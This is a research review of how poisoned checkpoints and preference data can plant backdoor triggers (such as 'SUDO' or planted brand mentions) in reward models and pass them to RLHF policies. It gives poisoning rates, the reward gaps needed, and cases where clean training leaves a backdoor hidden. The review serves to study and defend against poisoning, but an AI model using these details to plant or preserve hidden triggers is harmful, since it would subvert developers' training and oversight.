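This made the reward models better, particularly on unfamiliar data. The table shows accuracy in per cent for models based on Gemma 2B after training on 400,000 pairs. The last two tests use kinds of prompts and responses that differ from those in the training data.

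| Test | Checkpoint frozen | Ordinary training | Language head kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Feedback | 63.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| HHH-Alignment | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| MT-Bench | 69.5 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

Freezing the checkpoint, which would leave a trigger's effect on the hidden state intact, gave the worst results on all three tests. Developers therefore have good reason to avoid freezing, but equally good reason to use a method that preserves more of the checkpoint than ordinary training does.

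The large gap that Christian and colleagues saw after more than 630,000 pairs was between two of these models, one based on Gemma and one on Llama. Both had later also received ordinary training on the Skywork data. The researchers say the text loss could conceivably have preserved the bias, but they did not test this.

The two models may also not be a fair match, because their training data may differ. On Hugging Face, where developers publish models, the description of the Gemma-based model's first training stage lists one preference dataset, and the page for its Llama-based counterpart lists another. The datasets could overlap, but differences between them may explain part of the gap. The controlled runs are better evidence that the starting checkpoint matters, even though they used less data.

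### Abilities and other biases

Reward models also inherit abilities. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models trained from 40 chat models of up to 10.3 billion parameters, all on the same small dataset and each with its best learning rate. Replacing the Llama 3 model, the usual choice, with the best alternative of similar size raised the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%.

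The stage at which a developer takes the checkpoint mattered as well. A reward model built from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9. One built from a version that the Tulu 3 project had instruction-tuned scored 84.2. The score fell to 81.6 when the checkpoint had also been through DPO, and to 80.2 after reinforcement learning. (Malik and colleagues likewise found that abilities from post-training carry over.)

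Instruction tuning improved the safety score especially strongly, from 64.7 to 84.9. Both reward models were trained on the same preference data, so much of the ability to recognise a safe response came from the checkpoint. This makes it more plausible that a reward model could inherit a backdoor that suppresses recognition of harm.

Ahrabian and colleagues also found that half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 were built from Llama 3 models. Because so many reward models start from so few checkpoints, one poisoned release could affect many of them.

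Some flaws in a reward model do not come from its checkpoint. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models for several biases, and three of these models allow a rough comparison. Skywork trained two of them in the same way from different checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI trained the third, starting from the same Llama model as one of Skywork's.

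| Measure | Skywork, from Llama 8B | Allen Institute, from Llama 8B | Skywork, from Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a wrong answer that the user suggested | 31% | 58% | 24% |
| Accuracy lost when the right answer sounds unsure | 27 points | 23 points | 23 points |
| Correlation of preferred confidence with correctness | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Correlation of reward with the style of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
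| Correlation of reward with the style of Qwen3 8B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Correlation of reward with the style of Qwen2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The two Skywork models resemble each other more on agreement with the user than the two Llama-based models do, so the training appears to matter more than the checkpoint for that bias. The two Llama-based models are closer together on confidence. Three models are too few to show which factor is stronger, and the answer seems to depend on the bias.

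The results on style are clearer, and shared preference data explain them better than inheritance does. Fein and colleagues measured how likely a given language model was to write each response, compared with a panel of other models, and correlated this with the reward. The Qwen3-based reward model preferred Llama's style rather than Qwen3's, and all three reward models preferred the style of Qwen2.5 7B, which none of them came from. Fein and colleagues note that these model families are heavily represented in the public preference datasets.

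### From inherited biases to inherited triggers

These studies show that a preference can pass from a checkpoint into a reward model and survive training on clean data. None of them planted a backdoor, so the case for inherited triggers is an argument by analogy.

The analogy suggests at first that a trigger would last longer than a bias. A preference for love over freedom affects the scores of ordinary text, so preference data can correct it. If labellers choose a response about freedom over one about love, the loss pushes a Gemma-based model toward freedom. The movement of words such as "choice" and "neighbors" suggests that this happened, though part of the gap remained after 77,000 pairs. Training would not correct a trigger in this way if the trigger never occurred in the data.

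This reasoning depends on the trigger being as firmly established as the bias, and it may not be. A preference shared by a whole model family presumably rests on patterns throughout the pretraining data, and Christian and colleagues found it in models of very different sizes. A planted trigger may rest on only a few hundred documents or a short period of fine-tuning. It could depend on fewer weights, and incidental changes to them might destroy it.

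The available numbers slightly favour this objection. The triggers in Shen and colleagues' BERT models were gone after training on 512,000 clean examples, while the gap between the reward models that kept their language heads remained after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The comparison is loose because the models, training and measures all differed, but it doesn't support the idea that triggers are more durable.

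Whether a poisoned behaviour survives may also depend less on whether it has a trigger than on whether clean data contradict it. In pretraining experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, the product bias and the triggered gibberish survived, and only the jailbreak, which safety training directly opposes, did not.

Durability also matters only if the trigger affects the score. A value bias clearly can, because a model's notion of what is good is closely related to the signs of a good answer that the head learns to reward. The results on value bias are therefore stronger evidence about triggers that work through a similar concept, such as harm, than about a rare string that makes a model write a shell command.

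The findings on probability suggest another way a reward model might inherit a backdoor. If a reward model gives somewhat higher scores to responses to which its checkpoint assigns high probability, then a trigger in the prompt that makes the planted response very likely might also raise that response's score. The correlations with style suggest that this effect is weak for ordinary text, since each model's correlation with its own checkpoint's style was low, at 0.19 and 0.11 for the two Llama-based models and 0.06 for the Qwen3-based model. But a trigger can raise a response's probability from almost zero to almost one, a far larger change than the usual difference in style between two models. Nobody appears to have tested whether the reward also rises.

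The version of Gemma that Christian and colleagues trained to prefer words about authority comes closest to connecting the two kinds of inheritance. They planted the preference using just 360 examples, repeated 50 times. The preference had no trigger, and the researchers used the model only to validate their score, not to build a reward model. Building one would show whether a preference planted with so few examples survives conversion and clean preference training as well as one from pretraining does.

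## How a trigger in the reward model reaches a policy

A policy trained on a reward model with a planted trigger may not learn the backdoor. To learn it, the trigger must change the relative rewards of responses to the same prompt, and it must appear during the policy's training. The first condition follows from the training objective. The evidence for the second comes from experiments in which attackers planted the trigger through preference data, not through a checkpoint.

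### Reward shifts that cancel

Let λ be the size of the RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting model (the β of the objective given earlier), and let π₀(y | x) be the starting model's probability of response y to prompt x. The policy with the best balance of reward and drift is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

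If a trigger in the prompt adds the same amount c to the score of every response, it multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by e^(c/λ). The factor cancels, so the optimal policy stays the same however large c is. A prompt-side trigger changes the optimal policy only if it shifts the scores of some responses more than others.

As an example, take a triggered prompt to which the starting model gives a bad response 1% of the time. Let λ be 0.5, and suppose a clean reward model would score all the responses equally. If the trigger adds 2 to every score, the bad response stays at 1%. If it adds 2 to the bad response alone, that response's weight grows by a factor of e^4, or about 54.6, and its probability becomes

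0.01 × 54.6 / (0.01 × 54.6 + 0.99) ≈ 0.36

A trigger that added 5 to the bad response and 3 to the others would also give 36%, because only the difference of 2 counts.

Assuming equal clean scores favors the attacker. If the clean reward model scored the bad response 3 points below the others, a shift of 2 would leave it 1 point below, with a probability of about 0.14%. To reach 50% from a starting probability p, the bad response needs a score advantage of λ · log((1 − p)/p), which is 2.3 when p is 1% and 6.9 when p is one in a million.

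A smaller penalty makes the policy more sensitive. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* began its policy training with a penalty of 0.2, at which an advantage of 2 would raise the bad response from 1% to 99.6%. (These figures are calculations from the formula. Reward models differ in the scale of their scores, so a shift of 2 may be large in one and trivial in another.)

The formula also predicts what happens when a backdoor forces the hidden state to a fixed vector. If every response to a triggered prompt gets the same score, the optimal policy for that prompt is the starting model. Reinforcement learning meant to teach refusals would then give no incentive to refuse triggered prompts, although the policy would probably carry over refusals it had learned elsewhere.

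Training algorithms differ in how completely they remove a reward shift common to all attempts at a prompt. GRPO compares each attempt with others at the same prompt, so the shift cancels exactly. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm in the classic RLHF recipe, subtracts a second network's estimate of the expected reward, so the shift cancels only once that network has learned to predict it. *The Trickle-down Impact* starts this network as a copy of the reward model, so it may react to the trigger from the beginning.

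GRPO can also magnify a small difference in scores, because it usually divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of the group. If 16 attempts would score the same but one gets a bonus, that attempt's normalized score is √15, or about 3.9, whether the bonus was 0.1 or 10. Ordinary variation in the scores limits this effect.

A trigger in the response, by contrast, changes the score of only the responses that contain it, so the shift does not cancel out. If the shift is positive, the policy learns to write the trigger, even on ordinary prompts. The developer could spot a strange string in the policy's answers but might not notice a common phrase or product name. If the shift is negative, the policy learns to avoid the trigger, which it may never have written anyway.

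### Whether training meets the trigger

The formula describes the policy that training would produce if it covered every response to every prompt. In practice, the policy learns only from the prompts it receives and the responses it samples.

For a prompt-side trigger, the expected number of triggered prompts is the size of the prompt set multiplied by the share that contain the trigger. The final stage of Amazon's *Rufus-Air* recipe used 75,815 prompts. A phrase found in one prompt in a thousand would appear in about 76 of them. A string found in one prompt in a million would have an expected count of 0.08, so most such runs would never include it. If the trigger never appears in training, the policy has no opportunity to learn a separate behaviour for it.

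The attacker could try to get triggered prompts into the policy's training data, but that access might be enough to backdoor the policy without a corrupted reward model. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) found that a small amount of triggered data in the training set could plant a jailbreak backdoor during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses no reward model.

A response-side trigger reaches the reward model only if the policy samples it. The reinforcement learning stage in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* made 32,000 attempts (200 tasks, 16 attempts at each, ten passes through the set). Over that many attempts, a string that the policy wrote once in a million responses would appear about 0.03 times on average, and one it wrote once in 10,000 would appear about three times.

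Prompt-side triggers also depend on sampling, because the policy has to produce the response that the shifted scores favour. Suppose a trigger makes the reward model score compliance with harmful requests above refusal, but the starting policy complies only once in a thousand samples. In a group of 16, the chance of at least one compliant response is 1.6%. In nearly all groups, then, the reward model scores only refusals, and the policy gets no signal that compliance would have scored higher.

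### Policy gradients and best-of-n selection

PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's weights after each batch to make higher-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-n training instead samples n responses to each prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one, and fine-tunes the policy on the responses it kept. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used this method with 32 samples and three rounds.

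The table shows how a rare response-side trigger would fare under the two procedures. The best-of-32 columns assume that a triggered response always scores highest, that the fine-tuned policy reproduces exactly the share of triggered responses it was trained on, and that there are enough prompts for the trigger to appear. (These are calculations made here, not experimental results.)

| Starting chance per response | Expected appearances in 32,000 attempts | Groups of 16 with at least one | Share after one round of best-of-32 | Share after three rounds |
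|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.002% | 0.003% | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.16% | 0.3% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 320 | 15% | 28% | Nearly 100% |

While the trigger is rare, each round of best-of-n multiplies its share by about 32. A few rounds can therefore make a very unusual response normal, if it appears at all.

Policy-gradient training starts more slowly than best-of-32. In the simplest case, where the policy has one adjustable number for each response, an average step raises the probability of a rare favoured response by an amount proportional to the square of that probability. Going from one in 10,000 to one in 100 then takes about 110 times as long as going from one in 100 to one in ten. Best-of-32 achieves the first increase within two rounds. A real network shares weights between responses, so learning about one response can help or hinder learning about another, but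 the slow start remains a problem in practice.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) used GRPO to teach backdoored models to work out their own triggers. Early in training, the models almost never proposed a candidate that earned a substantial reward, and when they did, the update was too weak to make similar candidates more likely. The researchers had to store good candidates and use them to replace 10% of the sampled responses in later batches. Someone training an ordinary policy would have no reason to do this for a trigger they did not know about.

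### Experiments with triggers in the prompt

*BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the earliest test of this route and the easiest for the attacker. In its scenario, the attacker supplies the reward model that a victim uses to fine-tune a language model. Shi, Liu and colleagues trained the reward model from DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on film reviews, 10% of them poisoned with the trigger "cf". The policy was GPT-2, which classified reviews as positive or negative.

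The trigger worked on 97.23% of inputs to the reward model and 98.37% of inputs to the finished policy. Without the trigger, the policy's accuracy was 92.64%, compared with 93.76% for a policy trained without the attack. The attack added "cf" to prompts during reinforcement learning, so the policy was certain to encounter the trigger. The policy also had only two sensible answers to choose from, both common. Attacking open-ended responses would be harder, because the policy would have to find a behaviour it rarely shows.

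*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, tested that harder case. They took the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, added "SUDO" to the end of some prompts, and swapped the chosen and rejected responses for those prompts so that the harmful one was labeled as preferred. They trained reward models on this data, then used PPO to train Llama 2 policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

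The table gives the share of test pairs in which a 7B reward model scored the safer response higher, along with the result for policies trained on such a model.

| Poisoned share of the data | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No backdoor |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No backdoor |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | No backdoor after one pass, a weak one after two |
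| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No backdoor |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Backdoor |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Stronger backdoor |

Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning just 0.5% of the training data, or 212 examples, reduced a reward model's accuracy to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Backdooring the policy took ten times as much poisoned data. The policy's size did not affect this threshold, and its responses to clean prompts stayed as safe as before. To measure harm, they had the policies answer 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, removed the trigger from the text, and scored the answers with a clean reward model.

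The reward model's accuracy with the trigger barely changed between 4% and 5% poisoning, yet only the higher rate produced a backdoored policy. Accuracy measures how often the ranking flips, not the size of the reward gap. Rando and Tramèr found that the gap kept growing with the poisoning rate, and that the strongest reversals occurred on the pairs the reward model had ranked most confidently without the trigger. The formula for the optimal policy implies that a larger gap should have a larger effect.

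A higher poisoning rate also put more triggered prompts into PPO, because reward model training and PPO used the same prompts. Rando and Tramèr describe this reuse as a crucial assumption. To try to separate the number of exposures from the poisoning rate, they ran PPO twice over the data at 3% poisoning. This exposed the policy to about 2,550 triggered prompts, compared with about 2,130 in one pass at 5% (calculated here from the published counts), but the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. They concluded that the rate matters more than the absolute number. However, the reward model was also less corrupted at 3%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exposure.

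An attack limited to one subject needed less poison. When all the altered prompts were about murder, 3% poison was enough after a single pass, although the backdoor spread little to other harmful subjects. Concentrating the poison gives the policy more examples of the same kind of request.

The supervised fine-tuning data in these experiments also contained the poisoned examples, and the reward models started from the resulting checkpoints. The researchers did not train any of those checkpoints on clean preferences, which would have tested whether a reward model inherits a backdoor. They found that fine-tuning on the poisoned data alone did not produce a backdoor that worked on unseen prompts, so the reward model and PPO made the backdoor generalize. They also state that the attack works when the fine-tuning data are clean.

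The policies were not very good. An unpoisoned model often answered a harmful request with "Sorry, what?", and some others produced only an ellipsis. Stronger policies could explore differently, so the 5% threshold probably depends on this training setup.

*GREAT* reports successful PPO attacks at a much lower poisoning rate. It used angry remarks as triggers, poisoned only violent requests, and tested whether the model gave harmful answers to violent requests with angry remarks it had not seen before. Gemma-2B did so 57.3% of the time after PPO with 1% poisoning and 69.2% with 10%. After DPO, the rates were 61.7% and 76.0%.

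The same experiments tested "SUDO" as a trigger. It worked 62.5% of the time after PPO with 1% poisoning, although Rando and Tramèr had found no backdoor at that poisoning rate. Much of the 62.5% may not come from the trigger, because the Gemma model trained with "SUDO" also gave harmful answers to 42.0% of violent requests that had unfamiliar angry remarks in place of the trigger. The attack also had a narrower target, like the murder-only attack, and it poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data. The PPO figures measure the finished policies, so they can't show how much of the effect came through the reward model.

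DPO avoids the exposure problem because it trains the policy directly on the poisoned pairs, including responses the policy would seldom have sampled. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty et al., 2024) reports that poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data can plant a backdoor through DPO, whereas PPO requires at least 4%. DPO doesn't use a scalar reward model, so an attacker who relies on one has to use the less efficient method.

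The policy's starting model can also make a large difference. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train 22 language models on data in which 3% of the pairs taught them to mention a brand or a political topic after the words "What do you think?" Averaged over four such targets, mentions rose by 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B, 18 for Llama 3.1 8B and 82 for Qwen1.5-14B. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Because results varied this much under one recipe, a threshold measured in two Llama 2 models is weak evidence of how another policy would respond to a corrupted reward model.

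### Experiments with triggers in the response

*The Trickle-down Impact* tested its backdoor only in the reward model. The researchers altered 1% of the training data in each of four datasets by putting either "GOOD!" or "THAT IS A GOOD QUESTION!" at the start of a response and labelling that response as preferred. In reward models built from Llama 7B, adding "GOOD!" to the worse response made it score higher than the better one 85.5% of the time on average, and adding the longer trigger did so 88.4% of the time. Accuracy on clean pairs was 74.6% for models poisoned with "GOOD!" and 75.2% for those poisoned with the longer trigger, compared with 75.3% without poison.

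The experiments did not include training a policy on these reward models. A chatbot might well open an answer by praising the question, so a policy could find that trigger on its own. It would then probably learn to praise every question, and a developer might mistake this for ordinary flattery.

The same paper did test how a different flaw in reward models affects a policy. Ordinary reward models often fail to score the right answer to a question above the answer to a similar question. On Stack Exchange questions, an ordinary model ranked the right answer higher 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing, while a model with extra training on such cases did so 60.9% of the time. Their accuracy on the normal test was almost the same, at 67.3% and 67.9%. But human raters scored the policy trained on the better model higher for usefulness, at 57.8% compared with 50.9%. A flaw that hardly shows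 in a standard accuracy test can therefore affect a policy. Unlike a rare trigger, though, this flaw influenced the scores of ordinary answers throughout training.

Baumgärtner and colleagues studied both the reward model and the policy. Their attacker wants the policy to mention a company or group, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a positive or negative way. The mention acts as a trigger in the response rather than the prompt, and the attack succeeds if the policy learns to write it. They built the reward model from the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 XL, keeping its language head and using the score of one token as the reward. They built the policy from an 11-billion-parameter model in the same family.

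Poisoned pairs made up 1% of one preference dataset and 4.6% of another. In 87.8% of comparisons, reward models trained on the second dataset scored answers containing the planted mention above the answers people had preferred, up from 22.2% for a clean model. On the first dataset, the rate rose from 64.7% to 89.8%. The poison accounted for less of the final rate on that dataset because the clean model already favoured these answers, perhaps because a language model had written them.

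After three rounds of best-of-32, the attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted a success if the intended mentions kept increasing and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. For ten of the 12 positive targets, the mentions appeared in 95% or more, often in answers where the company or group was irrelevant. Negative mentions were harder to spread, and five combinations stayed at 3% or below.

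These results give two rough thresholds. Every attack succeeded where the policy already wrote the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its samples before best-of-n training began. At that rate, at least one of 32 samples contains the mention on more than four-fifths of prompts. With one exception, the attack also needed a reward model that preferred the planted answer at least 82.8% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, a response that beats a typical rival that often would have about a 26% chance of ranking first among 32, compared with 3% for an ordinary response. (This last estimate is a calculation made here.)

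The policies' supervised fine-tuning data also contained the planted mentions, which made the policies more likely to generate them. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who could corrupt only the reward model would probably have to target something a clean policy already mentions often. An attacker who relied on a backdoor the reward model inherited would face the same limit if the policy came from a clean checkpoint.

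They also used a clean reward model to rank the corrupted policies' answers. In the early rounds, it seldom chose answers with the planted mentions, even when they were available. It chose them often only after they dominated the samples. The corrupted scores therefore allowed a minority of responses to spread.

### Why a corrupted reward model can leave the policy intact

Researchers usually test a reward backdoor on prewritten pairs that include the kind of response the attacker wants. During policy training, the reward model can only reward such a response if the policy produces it. A backdoor that shows up in every test may therefore still have no effect on a policy that produces only safe responses.

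A model can also learn to prefer a response without learning to write it, as two DPO experiments illustrate. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained models on preference data in which 10% of the pairs favoured hostile statements about AI. After training, a Pythia model gave the hostile response the higher probability on 98.7% of the poisoned training pairs, and a Qwen model did so on 99.6%. On new prompts, the attack worked 30% of the time on the Pythia model and 7% on the Qwen model. Part of this gap may be a failure to generalise from the training prompts, but a model can also rank one response above another while giving both too little probability to write either.

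Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, compared reward models with the language models they came from. They took a Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on 1,000 pairs of medical advice in which the harmful answer counted as better. On a test set covering eight kinds of advice, the share of pairs in which it preferred the harmful answer rose from 0% to 87.6%. DPO on the same training pairs raised the language model's share from 24.8% to 66.8%. In a separate test with open-ended questions, none of 800 answers from DPO-trained models were misaligned.

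This corruption had no trigger, but it is another case in which a ranking reveals little about the size of the reward difference. Before the harmful training, the reward model scored sound advice about 37 points higher than harmful advice on average. Afterwards, it scored harmful advice only 2.6 points higher. With the same λ, the exponent in the policy formula would be about 14 times smaller, so the corrupted model would push a policy towards harm much less strongly than the original had pushed it towards safety. Rescaling the rewards before training, as many developers do, would shrink or remove this difference in strength.

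Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on their corrupted models, and they say the danger to policies is inferred. They point to a 2026 study of reinforcement learning with a language model as the grader, in which misalignment spread to the policy only after brief supervised training had helped it past a cold start, which is the same exploration problem that a rare trigger poses.

Clean training can also counteract the trigger. When the reward model rewards refusal on 95% of the prompts, the policy learns to refuse in general and may refuse triggered prompts too. The optimal-policy formula leaves out this interference because it treats each prompt separately. A network shares weights across prompts, so to learn that the trigger marks an exception, it needs enough triggered examples to outweigh the effect of the clean ones.

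The poisoning rates from these experiments therefore can't be used as thresholds for an inherited backdoor. Poisoned preference data corrupted the reward model and, when the developer reused the prompts, also brought the trigger into reinforcement learning. In several experiments it also trained the policy to give the unwanted response before reinforcement learning began. A poisoned checkpoint used only for the reward model can only shift the scores. For the policy to learn the backdoor, the trigger would have to appear by chance during reinforcement learning, and the policy would already need some tendency to give the favoured response, which it might have if it came from the same poisoned checkpoint.

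## When one checkpoint supplies the reward model, the policy or both

A developer can build the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint or from different ones. If one checkpoint is poisoned, that choice affects whether reinforcement learning passes the backdoor to a clean policy, removes it from a poisoned one or leaves it in place. The table compares the arrangements for a trigger in the prompt. No published experiment appears to have compared these arrangements with a planted trigger, so most entries are inferences from the optimal-policy formula and how the training algorithms work.

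| Built from the poisoned checkpoint | Training prompts never contain the trigger | Some training prompts contain the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | The policy stays clean | The policy can learn whatever the shifted scores favour, if it ever produces it |
| Policy only | The backdoor usually persists | Clean scores can train the backdoor away, if they penalise the planted behaviour |
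| Both | The backdoor usually persists | The scores may not penalise the planted behaviour, so it can remain |

The backdoor enters a new lineage only when the poisoned checkpoint supplies the reward model and the policy is clean. If the poisoned checkpoint supplies the policy, either alone or along with the reward model, the policy already has the backdoor before reinforcement learning begins.

### A poisoned reward model and a clean policy

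A reward model passes on much less than the checkpoint contained, because the policy can learn only responses it already sometimes writes. If the poisoned checkpoint responded to the trigger with a command that fetches a script from the attacker's server, a clean policy would practically never write that server's address by chance, so training with the reward model could not reinforce the command, however high its score. Training could reinforce complying with harmful requests or praising a company, because a clean policy may occasionally do either.

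The policy may also learn a different behaviour from the planted one. If the trigger happens to make the reward model favour long or confident answers, the policy learns to give such answers when the trigger is present, which might not help the attacker.

### A clean reward model and a poisoned policy

Reinforcement learning on prompts without the trigger can improve a poisoned policy's performance on ordinary tasks while leaving its backdoor intact. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, planting the backdoor made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. GRPO then recovered most or all of the lost performance without weakening the backdoor, which removed a clue that could have alerted a developer to the poisoning.

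A clean reward model can penalise the planted behaviour on triggered prompts, but this may not remove a very reliable backdoor. If the planted behaviour appears in 99.7% of attempts, as it did in the customer-service agent of *Malice in Agentland*, only about 5% of GRPO's groups of 16 contain any attempt without it. In the other groups every attempt is penalised, so the penalty cancels. A backdoor that works half the time is much easier to train away, because nearly every group contains both kinds of attempt.

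The penalty for drifting from the starting model also protects the backdoor, because here the starting model is the poisoned one. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, the optimal policy reduces the planted response from 99.7% to 1% only if the reward model scores it at least 5.2 points below the alternatives. For a response that starts at 50%, a gap of 2.3 is enough. (Both figures are calculations from the formula.)

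All of this assumes that people would ordinarily prefer responses without the planted behaviour. They would usually mark down a harmful answer, but perhaps not an otherwise good answer that recommends the attacker's product.

### When both models come from the poisoned checkpoint

A reward model that shares the policy's backdoor may fail to correct it. Suppose the trigger makes the policy give a bad response half the time, and a clean reward model would score that response 3 points below a good one. With λ = 0.5, training against the clean reward model reduces the bad response's frequency to about 0.25%. The next table shows what happens to this policy, and to a clean policy that gives the bad response once in a million samples, if the trigger also raises the bad response's score relative to the good one's.

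| Inherited advantage of the bad response | Final score gap | Poisoned policy, starting at 50% | Clean policy, starting at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.25% | Practically zero |
| 2 | −1 | 12% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | One in a million |
| 4 | +1 | 88% | Seven in a million |

A reward shift too small to visibly affect a clean policy can therefore preserve a backdoor in a poisoned one. The shift only has to offset part of the penalty the bad response would otherwise receive, not make that response score best. The sampling problem also disappears, since the poisoned policy already produces the response.

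An attack that forces the hidden state to a fixed vector would remove the correction completely, because the optimal policy for triggered prompts would then be the starting model, which contains the backdoor.

Still, a shared checkpoint doesn't guarantee this outcome. If the trigger lowers all scores equally, the bad response still scores just as far below the others. The reward model may also give the finished response a low score even though the policy generated it.

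A reward model may favour responses from related models even without a trigger. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model, or a closely related one, higher than other reward models did. The preference was slight, but it remained when the researchers separated the models by training data. Fein and colleagues found only weak correlations between reward and the style of a model's own checkpoint.

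Language models used as judges are not reliably lenient towards outputs that share their origin either. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 judges favoured their own outputs, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. A general preference for familiar text is therefore a weak reason to expect a reward model to fail to correct the policy. A stronger reason is that the trigger could change how the reward model represents the request.

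### How shared knowledge helps the policy find the reward

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) showed in *Taken out of context* that a policy can find a strange reward quickly if earlier training data described the behavior that earns it. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, on descriptions of fictional chatbots. One of these, Pangolin, answered in German. The data contained about 300 wordings of this fact but no examples of Pangolin's answers. They trained a control model on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin, which made up less than 10% of it.

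Both models then learned through PPO to write film reviews as Pangolin, from prompts in English that did not mention German. The reward was

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · german(y)

where sentiment(y) runs from 0 to 1, and german(y) is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. After 500 steps, the model that had read about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. The control never discovered the bonus. It learned to write very positive reviews instead and levelled off at about 0.95, close to the most it could earn in English.

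The researchers wrote the bonus for German into the reward function as a rule, so the experiment did not test whether a reward model would inherit such a preference. It does show how a poisoned checkpoint could affect the policy. If documents in the pretraining data connect a trigger with a behaviour, a policy built from that checkpoint may try the behaviour often enough for the reward to reinforce it. A reward model built from the same checkpoint might also have learned the connection, but the connection would have to raise the score it gives the behaviour.

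After reinforcement learning, the model also tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. A few triggered prompts could likewise teach a policy a broader behaviour than the original backdoor, and that behaviour would be more harmful but also easier to notice.

### Hidden preferences that pass between related models

There is also some evidence, from research on subliminal learning, that a clean policy is more easily influenced by a judge built from its own base model. In subliminal learning, one model acquires another's trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train small Llama and Qwen policies to write lists of invented words or numbers. They built the judge from the policy's own base model and gave it a preference for one animal, through instructions or fine-tuning.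 The reward for each list was the log-probability the judge assigned to it.

Each run had a twin whose judge favoured a different animal. In 17 of 48 combinations of policy, judge, type of list and pair of animals, the policy's preferences moved detectably towards the animal its judge favoured, and one more combination narrowly missed the threshold for detection. The changes were small, altering the ratio of the two animals' probabilities by roughly 2% to 18% (calculated here from the published averages), and the animals that the policies named hardly changed. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the effect disappeared in both combinations they tested.

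No combination reached the threshold when the judge came from the other model family. None of 16 tests with larger judges, including judges from the policy's own family, reached it either. The preference still affected these judges' scores, but it favoured different lists, which did not move the policy in the same direction.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect when a judge only marked which of the policy's number lists it preferred. The judge and the policy were both Qwen 2.5 7B, and the study left other pairings to future work. The researchers chose the labels by subtracting a neutral judge's score from the biased judge's, which isolated the bias far better than ordinary preference labelling would.

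These experiments resemble a case where someone publishes a poisoned version of a popular model, a developer builds a reward model from it, and the policy comes from the clean original. The resemblance is limited because the animal preferences had no trigger and neither study used a scalar head. A new head might destroy the close match between the judge's scores and the policy's weights that the effect seems to depend on.

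Despite the failure across families, a reward backdoor can still pass from one family to another, because a reward for recognisable behaviour works without a hidden match between the models. In *BadGPT*, the policy learned the backdoor from a reward model of another family.

### Reasons to share a checkpoint

Developers have ordinary reasons to build the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint. Malik and colleagues trained one policy with PPO on 17 reward models. The policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table leaves out three reward models that they deliberately made poor.

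| Source of the reward model | Preference data | Reward model's benchmark score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (nine models) | Tulu, some with Skywork added | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (three models) | Tulu, some with Skywork added | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (two models) | Skywork only | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking one answer out of 16, but they improved the policy least. One of the deliberately poor Tulu-based models, with a benchmark score of 42.0, raised the policy to 56.4, the same score the policy reached with the best Llama-based one. The researchers advise building the reward model from the policy's own lineage. A developer who does this with a poisoned checkpoint will have the backdoor in both models.

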